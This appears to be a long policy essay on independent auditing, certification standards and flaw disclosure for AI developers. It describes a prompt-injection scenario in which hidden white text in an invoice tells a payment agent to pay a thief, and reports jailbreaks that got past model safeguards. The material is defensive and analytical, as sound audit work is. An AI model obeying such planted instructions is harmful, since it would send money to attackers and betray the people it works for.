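Anthropic had the right to veto METR's critical review of October 2026 but didn't use it. Audited companies rarely have such a veto, but they usually choose the auditor, pay the fee, negotiate the scope and control access to the records. An auditor who reports bad news risks losing the client, and a reputation for leniency may attract new ones.

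AI developers can often decide whether to have an outside assessment. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI companies, describes assessments that its members arrange "where appropriate". Many assessors are small organisations that could easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*.

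An assessor can also depend on a company without taking its money. METR has said it doesn't charge AI companies for its evaluations, but it can't review a company's internal systems without the company's permission. A Redwood Research commenter on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". Losing them would be a much bigger threat to an organisation that mainly evaluates unreleased models.

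### The Gujarat trial

The best causal evidence on this problem comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to hire auditors, who measure emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. The scheme had strong protections on paper. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and recertification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

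Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but doing one properly at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. For two years, 233 randomly chosen plants followed new rules and another 240 kept the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

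- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

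Near the end of the second year, the engineers made back-checks at plants in both groups.

| Pollution readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference (false passes) | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules cut false passes by about 80%. Under the old rules, auditors tended to report plants as just within the limit, where they would attract little attention. For airborne particles, auditors reported 73% of plants as between three quarters of the limit and the limit, but only 19% were in that range when back-checked.

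Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the share of readings they passed was 18 percentage points lower at plants that hadn't hired them. Better auditors joining the new scheme therefore can't explain the result.

Average pollution also fell at plants under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because of cleaner wastewater. That figure depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts. This makes sense, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. About a tenth of the plants had lost their water or electricity as a punishment in the year before the trial.

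The trial tested the whole package at once, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but Duflo and colleagues didn't randomise that step.

### What carries over to AI

Gujarat already had certified auditors, limits on their workload, compulsory rotation and the threat of expulsion. The auditors still did not report honestly while the plants they audited chose and paid them. A plan for AI audits that relies mainly on accreditation could easily fail in the same way.

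Back-checks would work well for some AI findings. A second team could rerun a capability test or trace a sample of approvals through the access logs. If an auditor invents five findings and the second team rechecks a random 20% of all findings, the chance that it examines at least one invented finding is 1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%.

Other AI findings are much harder to recheck. Gujarat's engineers measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same places and with the same methods, so a large gap between their readings was suspicious. If a second red team breaks a safeguard that the first couldn't, the first may have been honest but less skilled. Paying auditors for agreement with a second team might also discourage them from reporting anything unusual.

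Random assignment is also harder in frontier AI because only a few teams can do a deep review, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. Each new team that learns a developer's secrets adds to the risk of a leak.

The effect on pollution also depended on a regulator that could shut off a plant's electricity. An honest audit of an AI company may change very little if nobody acts on it.

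### How audits have failed

Enron, an American energy company, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from the account. People at Andersen knew enough to be worried, but the partners who needed to keep Enron happy could overrule the specialists. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. A firm that audits AI safeguards would have a similar conflict of interest if it had helped the developer design them.

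The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated much of the checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. The FAA lets some Boeing employees approve work on its behalf, although Boeing pays them. A congressional investigation reported that 39% of respondents to a 2016 company survey said they had felt undue pressure. Boeing made the MCAS flight-control software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials didn't learn of the change. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

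Congress has since given the FAA more control over who these employees are, but it didn't abolish the system. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that replacing these employees would take about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion. A government that wanted to check AI developers without relying on their employees would have a smaller industry to cover, but would have to compete with that industry for experts.

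In a March 2026 controversy over SOC 2 reports, a former client of the compliance start-up Delve, writing under the pseudonym DeepDelver, accused it of producing fake evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for firms that approved them without real checks (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). The allegations remain unproven. Delve's founders denied them and called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and data taken out of context, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways".

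Whatever happened at Delve, a compliance software company that refers many clients to an auditor may matter more to that auditor than any single client does. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* warns that auditors' independence comes into question if they accept unrealistic deadlines, or if the platform that refers clients to them promises favourable results.

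### Payment and conflicts of interest

Making companies disclose what they pay their auditors is the cheapest remedy, but it is weak by itself. Enron published its payments to Andersen about eight months before it went bankrupt, and few people seem to have recognized the threat to Andersen's independence. For AI, disclosure should also cover free computing and model access, since a non-profit auditor may depend on these more than on cash.

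Brundage and colleagues also want standard contract terms, which would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. American law already bars an accounting firm from auditing a company for a year if certain top executives at the company recently worked on its audit for that firm. Such rules would shrink the pool of experts, which is a serious problem in a small field. Brundage and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, both used to work at OpenAI.

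Pooled payment addresses the conflict of interest more directly. Companies would pay a levy into a fund, and the fund would choose the auditors. Duflo and colleagues cite related evidence from credit ratings, where one agency was paid by the companies it rated and another by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Frontier developers could afford the levy, since even the deeper audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would cost a few million dollars a year. The larger problem is that whoever runs the fund would have a lot of power, and could choose weak auditors or give in to pressure from the companies paying the levy. A flat fee like Gujarat's would also suit AI badly, because one developer may have ten times as many systems as another. The Gujarat trial doesn't show how well a levy would work, because the researchers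 raised the money for the pool themselves.

The fund would also need some control over the scope of the audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Even an auditor with no financial ties to the company could have produced a useless report under that law.

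### Accreditation and inspection

Before accrediting an auditor or certifier, an accreditation body's assessors read its files, watch its audits and look for conflicts of interest. For example, under the general international rules for certifying management systems, a certifier that has advised a company on its system should wait two years before certifying it. ISO/IEC 42006, which the next section covers, adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems.

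Auditors must pay fees and spend months preparing for accreditation, which works only if the accreditor can recognise good work. That is difficult while experts still disagree about how to test a safeguard. An early scheme might reward tidy paperwork because it is easier to judge than the quality of an audit.

An inspector of auditors also reviews finished audits, somewhat like Gujarat's back-checks. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its standards would need government approval, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

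The PCAOB's inspections suggest that auditors need to be inspected. In about 39% of the audits its staff reviewed in 2024, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The staff pick risky audits to review, so the overall rate is probably lower, but 39% is still a poor result more than 20 years after the board began its work.

There is also some evidence that the inspections help. Several foreign governments kept the board's inspectors out, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare auditors the board could inspect with those it couldn't. In a 2016 study, he found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business.

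The board had a budget of about $400 million in 2025, funded mostly by the companies whose audits it oversees. A similar board for AI audits could be far smaller, but its inspectors would need the same rare skills as the auditors. They would also need their own cooling-off rules. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG learned in advance which audits the board would inspect. They got this information from contacts at the board, in some cases through former board employees whom KPMG had hired.

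Peer review, in which accounting firms examine one another's work, is a cheaper alternative. SOC 2 auditors already undergo it, and the accountants' institute, the AICPA, tightened it in 2026. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) reports that reading one audit file often isn't enough. Reviewers who find warning signs, such as implausibly fast work, may compare about five audits from different partners. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests would suggest that the firm hadn't tailored its work to each client.

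This test is sensible, and an inspector of AI auditors could use it too. But peer review happens only after a firm has done the work. Lema's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*, a blog post from a security vendor, points out that a new firm can advertise its enrolment before anyone has reviewed its work. An AI scheme could avoid this by labelling new auditors as provisional until an inspector has examined their first few audits.

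### Liability and safe harbours

Another option is to let people who relied on a negligent audit sue the auditor. This gives auditors a reason to be careful even if nobody inspects them, but also a reason to choose a narrow scope and fill the report with disclaimers. A large accounting firm can insure itself against lawsuits, but one large judgment could bankrupt a small non-profit, and insurers have little experience with which to price the risk.

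A safe harbour is a legal or contractual promise not to punish people for certain work done in good faith. For AI auditors, it could mean that a developer can't sue them for trying to break its safeguards. (The section on disclosure covers protections for outside testers.) The drawback is that it may also protect careless auditors and leave their victims without compensation. Brundage and colleagues therefore want to limit it to auditors who follow established best practices. That condition is reasonable, but people will disagree about which practices count as established because the field is so young.

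### Two kinds of expertise

An independent auditor can still be incompetent, and AI audits need skills that are rarely found together. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance, internal controls and evidence. She notes that the White House accord on AI (covered in a later section) calls for outside assessments without defining who is qualified to do them. Desai's company sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from formal qualifications, but her description of the skills gap seems right.

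Suppose a developer claims that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release. An experienced accountant would ask a source the safety team doesn't control for a complete list of releases, then check whether each has a dated test report. They might find a missing report within a day, but they probably couldn't tell whether the tests were any good or whether a better prompt would have doubled the score.

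A machine-learning researcher could judge the tests but might accept the company's own list of releases and so miss a model that was released without being tested. Researchers also tend to look for interesting failures, while much of an audit is checking dull records consistently.

The skills an auditor needs depend on what is being audited. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into audits of models, of the systems around them and of governance. Ordinary IT auditors can do much of the systems work, such as checking access controls and logs, and established audit methods also suit governance. Audits of models need AI specialists, who are scarce, and go out of date fastest.

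Mixed teams are the obvious solution, and Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or consortia when one organisation lacks the necessary range of expertise. But each half of the team then has to trust work it can't fully check. A useful precaution would be to have the specialists explain to the accountants what result would have changed their conclusion.

### Auditors inside the company

Many large companies, including most listed companies and banks, also have an internal audit department, which examines the company's controls and reports to the board of directors instead of to the managers it examines. In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at frontier developers covered company-wide governance or checked whether developers followed their own safety frameworks. Most outside work assessed particular models or was done for security certificates such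 as SOC 2.

Unlike outside auditors, internal auditors can look at sensitive systems without confidential information leaving the company, and they are there all year. They could check every month that a classifier still covers all the traffic, while an outside team might see it working only on the day of its visit. Internal auditors can also examine models that only staff use, which most outside assessments leave out.

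If internal auditors report directly to the board, the managers responsible for a release can't easily suppress a finding that would delay it. But the auditors still work for the company and may hope for promotion there. If the founder dominates the company, the board may not want to hear bad news either.

Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a hybrid arrangement for internal audit, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists. Outsourcing all of internal audit may not make it more independent. Enron outsourced much of its internal auditing to Andersen, the same firm that audited its accounts. An AI developer that outsources internal audit should at least keep that work separate from its external audit.

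Outsiders will probably trust internal audit less than an independent review, since they rarely see internal audit reports. Internal audit could still make outside audits better and cheaper by keeping records in order and finding simple faults early. External auditors would have to retest some of the internal auditors' work before relying on it.

### The case against strict entry rules

Strict qualifications for AI auditors could exclude some of the best ones. METR, for example, sent only one person for its March 2026 review inside Anthropic. A rule that required years of formal audit experience, expensive insurance and a large compliance department would keep out many groups like it, but might admit a big accounting firm that had never managed to break an AI safeguard. State registries of auditors, covered in a later section, could have this effect if they set the wrong requirements.

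The accounting researchers Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small firms stopped auditing public companies after the 2002 law that created the PCAOB. These firms tended to do worse work than the small firms that stayed, so the rules apparently improved the market. But financial auditing already had a large profession with settled methods. Frontier AI has few experts, and many of them work in small organisations, so the harm from losing even three or four good teams could outweigh the benefit of keeping out a dozen bad ones.

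Brundage and colleagues propose tiered accreditation with endorsements for specialities, which would let a small group qualify to test biological safeguards without qualifying to audit a company's finances or data centres. A think tank, interface, wants the European Union and its member states to support assessors with grants and competitions, which could help small groups afford the entry costs.

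I would make the independence rules strict for everyone and the organisational requirements much lighter for small groups. A three-person team can disclose its funding and refuse consulting work from the developer as easily as a large firm can. It could do only the technical tests and leave record-keeping and insurance to a lead auditor. The team would then depend on the lead auditor for work, so its contract should let it publish any disagreement with the final report.

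## AI standards and certification schemes

Even a competent, independent auditor needs criteria, and many organisations have written them for AI. Some standards describe how a company should manage its AI work, others list the protections it should have, and the private scheme AIUC-1 also includes test attacks on the product every three months. Most applicants sell ordinary AI products, such as customer-service agents. Frontier developers hold some of the same certificates, although the schemes cover dangers such as biological weapons only briefly, if at all.

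### ISO/IEC 42001 and the rules for its certifiers

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for AI, in December 2023. It works much like ISO/IEC 27001, but the company must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. An annex lists 38 controls, including ones for data quality, testing before release, event logs and a way for staff to raise concerns.

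ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum score for how a model behaves. A company must plan how to test its model and record the results, but it chooses the tests and the scores it will accept. A certified company could sell a chatbot that fails on one in five jailbreak attempts, provided that the company had assessed the risk, an authorized manager had accepted that risk, and staff had followed the plan. ISO/IEC 27001 certificates have the same limitation. Anthropic received its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025 from Schellman, the firm that Avani Desai runs.

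A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the certifiers. Published in July 2025, it supplements the general rules for certifying management systems (ISO, 2025). It covers conflicts of interest and what auditors must know about AI. According to ISO's table of contents, 14 of its 31 pages explain how to calculate the length of an audit. Audit length matters because the easiest way for a certifier to undercut its rivals is to send fewer people for fewer days.

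India's accreditation board, NABCB, uses its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) to check certifiers against these rules. A certifier may not carry out internal audits for a client, even if it calls the work an "inspection" or "assessment". It may point out opportunities for improvement during an audit, as long as it doesn't recommend specific solutions.

BSI, Britain's national standards body, gives a shortage of qualified auditors as one reason for the new rules, and says that AI developers provide many of Britain's AI assurance services. BSI sells certification, so it may benefit from these claims, but both fit the evidence in the previous section. The supply of accredited certifiers is growing. For example, the American firm Aprio was accredited in July 2026, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance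 Standard* (2026).

### NIST's framework and overlays

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance built around four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (work out what a system is for and whom it could harm), measure (assess the risks) and manage (deal with them). NIST does not certify organizations against the framework, so a company can call itself "aligned" with it regardless of how much work it has done.

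In December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 for public comment. The draft is called the SI Risk Management Framework because NIST's recent documents use "super intelligence" (SI) where older ones used "AI". It keeps the four functions.

NIST's planned control overlays are more concrete. An overlay adapts controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue, to a particular situation. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* lists overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. An overlay for agents could specify, for instance, that the rule against giving people more access than they need also applies to an agent's own login. Assessors could then check that control as they do any other, by examining, interviewing and testing. For developers, NIST (2025) wants to connect the catalogue to its draft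 guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models.

Progress on the overlays has been slow. NIST intended to publish the first draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January 2026 it circulated the *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), which only proposed contents for a general volume and one on predictive AI. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems COSAiS* (2025), still listed no published overlays that month. The overlays will be optional even when finished, and NIST says organisations can borrow "as many – or as few – suggestions" as apply to them. If a supplier claims to follow an overlay, a customer should therefore ask which controls it left out.

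### European standards

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, has published EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. The standard is based on a British government code of practice from January 2025. ETSI first issued it as a technical specification that spring, then made it a European Standard around the end of the year.

The standard's 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. They include assessing threats, protecting the supply chain, documenting data and prompts, testing, and monitoring behaviour. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. For example, developers must test a system before they release it, but using independent testers is only recommended. A company can declare that it meets the standard without an outside check. Because the standard covers only security,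 a system that meets it could still give bad medical advice.

Two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards to support the European Union's AI Act, on subjects including risk management, data quality, bias, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and quality management. The standards are for the Act's "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and don't directly cover frontier models. A later section covers the legal force they will have.

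ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company judge risks against its own objectives, whereas the EU AI Act is about harm to people's health, safety and rights from a particular product. The CEN and CENELEC committee therefore drafted its own quality-management standard, prEN 18286, instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001. The draft went out for public comment in October 2025. The project had already missed its original deadline of April 2025, and CEN and CENELEC adopted a faster procedure to get the main standards out by the end of 2026. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft, so the criteria behind a certificate that cites a prEN standard may still change.

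### The Cloud Security Alliance and HITRUST

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue whose first edition (July 2025) had 243 controls. The association's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) gives auditors steps for checking each control at a company that develops models.

Some of the steps are very good, such as the check on secure development. The auditor gets a complete list of the models the company built or changed during the period and compares it with training logs and deployment systems. The auditor then draws a sample and confirms that each model in it went through adversarial testing before release. This would catch an untested model that a machine-learning researcher might miss by trusting the company's own list.

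Under the guidelines, auditors should also review any SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 reports the company has and check that they cover the systems used for training. Reusing evidence saves money, but a customer who sees several certificates may think that several teams have examined the company, when the later auditors mostly read the first auditor's report.

HITRUST, a certifier that began in American health care, has offered an AI security certification since late 2024. The certification adds as many as 44 AI controls to one of HITRUST's ordinary security assessments. An outside firm does the assessment, and HITRUST reviews the work and issues the certificate.

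A company can "inherit" controls that its cloud provider has already had certified. HITRUST says a health company may be able to inherit 85% of an assessment's requirements this way. Inheritance is reasonable for the locks on a data centre, but a cloud provider can't know whether a hospital has connected its chatbot to the wrong patient records.

HITRUST also claims that its approach works, because organisations with its certificates did not report a breach over a two-year period. This evidence has the same selection problem as the insurance figures for Cyber Essentials, and HITRUST doesn't compare these organisations with similar uncertified ones. The claim also covers HITRUST certificates in general, so it provides little evidence about the AI controls.

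### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a scheme for AI agents, which use tools to take actions such as sending emails or issuing refunds. It belongs to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance for such agents and helps fund Brundage's non-profit, AVERI. The July 2026 version, which accompanies AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, has 51 requirements, some of them optional, on subjects from customer data to false answers.

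An audit firm reviews the company's policies, settings and logs once a year. AIUC runs the technical tests itself. At least every three months, testers try to make the agent obey malicious instructions, give harmful or false answers, or use its tools without authorisation. AIUC issues the certificate after reviewing the auditor's work.

Retesting is the best feature of the scheme. If a company changes its agent at a random time, the next quarterly test comes about six and a half weeks later on average, compared with six months for a yearly test. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which it says supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI security, and a certificate based on a single test does not provide for either.

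Certification schemes also have to update the attacks they test with. AIUC-1 suggests the 2023 edition of a NIST taxonomy as a source of attack types. NIST finished a newer edition in March 2025, and in November NIST (2026) released another draft that focuses on agents.

AIUC-1's requirement on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse is much weaker than its requirements on tool use. A company must "implement or document" guardrails, so it seems able to comply just by describing its model supplier's protections. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements in this area.

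Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC writes the requirements, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. AIUC also accredits the auditors. The accounting firm Sensiba says it had provisional status while it completed a witness audit, in which the accreditor observes the auditor's work. It announced full accreditation in November (Sensiba, 2026). The applicant chooses its auditor and which agent to submit, and AIUC-1 doesn't define "agent".

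AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they lose money when a certified agent causes losses. This argument is reasonable for ordinary claims but weaker for disasters, because an insurer pays only up to the policy limit, however much harm the agent does.

According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's team first helps the applicant fix gaps, then tests the agent, and the audit comes last. AIUC therefore tests repairs it helped to make. The two-year wait for certifiers of management systems is meant to prevent this kind of conflict of interest.

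AIUC acknowledges some of these limits. It discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance and says that certification shouldn't be "treated as synonymous with assurance". It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers can spread the same false confidence to everyone.

AIUC-1 is gaining support anyway. BSI now audits the operational controls (BSI, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), and the Cloud Security Alliance has added AIUC-1 certificates to its public registry. In November, the software company BlackLine said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn one (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

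AIUC-1 received its biggest endorsement in October, when the accountants' institute, the AICPA, began to offer it alongside SOC 2 examinations. The combination makes sense because SOC 2 covers the company's general controls and AIUC-1 covers the agent. The partners claim this is the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). "Comprehensive" is an overstatement, because AIUC-1 requires little on catastrophic misuse. The SOC 2 criteria may also change, as the AICPA is taking comments on a revision until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026).

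### Security levels for model weights

In 2024, RAND proposed five security levels, each describing the strongest attacker that a company could probably stop from stealing a frontier model. Outsiders can't use any of the schemes above to learn which attackers could steal one.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
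| SL2 | Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state, standard operation | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Leading state, top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND recommended measures for each level, such as keeping model weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. But the levels are a researchers' proposal, not a formal standard, and no public scheme appears to certify companies against them. The assessments that reportedly placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 were private.

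A certifier could check whether a company had taken the recommended measures, but verifying that they worked would be much harder. A good red team could imitate a level 3 attacker fairly well, but nobody is going to hire a thousand people for several years to test level 5. A certificate for the highest levels would therefore be based mostly on examining the design, and should make that clear.

### Checking one requirement in three ways

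Suppose a company sells an agent, built on its own model, that reads suppliers' invoices and pays them. A thief sends an invoice containing white text on a white background that tells the agent to pay a different bank account. How would each kind of scheme check that the agent ignores the hidden instruction?

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would start with the risk assessment. If it lists hidden instructions as a risk, the auditor checks who is responsible for that risk, which controls that person chose, and whether the planned tests took place. If it doesn't, the auditor may ask why, but the standard doesn't name this attack as something every company must defend against. The auditor could complete the audit without anyone sending the agent a malicious invoice.

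Under the Cloud Security Alliance's catalogue, auditors must examine this kind of attack. The guidelines on input validation call for filters that cover manipulation in several languages and in images as well as text. Auditors confirm that the filters exist, read the company's red-team reports and check that the findings led to improvements. They might discover that a filter checks emails but not scanned attachments. They still depend on the red team's skill, and the guidelines for model providers don't require that team to be independent. For companies that build applications on models, the alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tells auditors to look for tests by independent specialists.

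Under AIUC-1, testers would send an AI agent malicious invoices to see whether it pays them. AIUC gives a similar example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The auditor examines the tool's settings, transaction limits and records, while testers try to trigger forbidden actions. Human approval of payments is only a supplemental control in that example, so a certified agent may be able to pay without it.

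| Scheme | Main evidence | Fault it should find | Fault it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Risk assessment, test plans, records of decisions | Nobody is responsible for the risk | A filter that doesn't work |
| AI Controls Matrix | Filter settings, red-team reports, repairs | Scanned attachments bypass the filter | Attacks the red team never tried |
| AIUC-1 | Results of attacks on the agent, plus settings and logs | The agent pays the thief | A weakness added after the latest test |

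Only the third approach measures what the agent does. But even if testers send 300 malicious invoices and none works, the zero-failure bound still allows about a 40% chance that a thief who sends 50 will get at least one payment. The transaction limit may therefore matter more than the test score, because it caps the loss from each payment even when the agent is fooled.

### What a process certificate is worth

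Critics say a certificate for good process reveals little about how a model behaves. This is true of ISO/IEC 42001, which doesn't require any particular behaviour. Defenders reply that a process audit makes someone responsible for each risk and leaves records that others can check.

Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap supports both sides. A red team could have missed the gap if its requests happened to go through traffic that the classifier still covered. An auditor who asked for daily coverage records might have found it in an afternoon. Records are often better evidence than attacks when the fault is that a control isn't running. Yet the gap probably fell mostly after Anthropic received its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, and a customer couldn't learn from such a certificate whether the auditors had looked at that classifier.

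AIUC advises banks to keep records of an agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls, permissions and human approvals, and to treat the model's own account of its reasoning as unverified. A model's written reasoning may not match how it reached its decision. After an incident, an investigator can use these records to establish what the agent did and who approved the settings that allowed it. Meeting minutes and signed policies are much less useful for this.

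The defenders' argument doesn't show that certified companies have safer models. No study seems to have compared their models with those of uncertified companies, and there is little evidence that the older ISO/IEC 27001 reduces breaches. I would treat ISO/IEC 42001 as a reasonable minimum standard for how a company is organised, and give it almost no weight in judging whether a model will resist attack. A customer who needs to know that should ask for the latest test results, the exact version of the product tested, and a list of changes made since.

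## Disclosing flaws and incidents

Certificates and tests give people reason to expect that a control will work, but disclosed flaws and incidents show where controls have failed, and they sometimes contradict the tests. In FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison, none of the ready-made attacks was a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports a universal jailbreak that gets the same model to help with cyberattacks.

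A record of disclosed flaws and incidents is useful only if it is fairly complete, because a developer with no reported flaws may have excellent safeguards or may have no way to receive reports.

### How software companies handle flaws

Most large software companies use coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker, with enough detail to reproduce it. The maker then triages the report by confirming that the flaw is real, identifying the affected versions, and rating its severity, usually on a common scale from 0 to 10. Engineers write and test a fix while the researcher keeps the flaw private.

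The researcher keeps the flaw private only until a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, allows 45. Once the fix is out or the deadline has passed, the finder or the maker publishes the details. The flaw also gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, such as CVE-2021-44228, so that everyone can refer to it unambiguously.

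Without a deadline, a maker could acknowledge the researcher's report and never fix the flaw. An auditor can also use the published dates to see how long the maker took to release a fix, and then check how long the audited company took to install it.

AI companies use this system for their ordinary software. In July 2026 OpenAI told the software company JFrog about a flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

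### Where AI flaws fit badly

A software patch usually removes the faulty code, so the same attack stops working. AI developers can rarely find the faulty part of a model, so they retrain the model or add a filter, which makes the attack succeed less often.

Anthropic had to respond in June 2026 after researchers at Amazon got around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Its new classifier blocks their technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Someone who keeps trying could still get past it, though Anthropic says what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. A notice that a jailbreak is "fixed" should therefore give the jailbreak's success rate before and after the fix, and the change in false refusals.

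The same jailbreak may also work on models from several companies that share no code, whereas a CVE identifier normally refers to a flaw in particular versions of particular products. The finder has to tell each company separately. Reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). If the finder tells only one company and publishes after that company's fix, the other companies' models are still exposed.

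People also disagree about how serious a jailbreak is, and in the Amazon case the disagreement had major consequences. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one instance it wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. On 12 June, three days after the model's release, the US government put export controls on it. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

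Anthropic says every other model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company had an interest in a low rating. But Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the government's report and called the behaviour "the model working as intended", according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic had sent her the report but wasn't paying her.

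Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Reviewers score a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers can raise but not lower. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find the Log4Shell flaw (CVE-2021-44228). This would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today, because every scanner now detects that flaw.

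Measuring severity against what attackers can already do is reasonable, but it means a jailbreak becomes less severe on this scale whenever a competitor releases a capable model with weak safeguards, even though the jailbroken model is as dangerous as before. The draft covers only cyberattacks, and developers would still do much of the scoring themselves.

### A standard report and a safe harbour

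In March 2025, 34 researchers proposed a disclosure system designed for AI. Its main parts are a standard report, legal protection for the people who send it, and a centre that passes it on (Longpre and Appel, 2025, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*).

The report identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy it violates. If the flaw is a bad output, the finder should also say how often it appears in response to relevant prompts. Otherwise, a developer who tries the prompt once and gets a refusal might dismiss the report.

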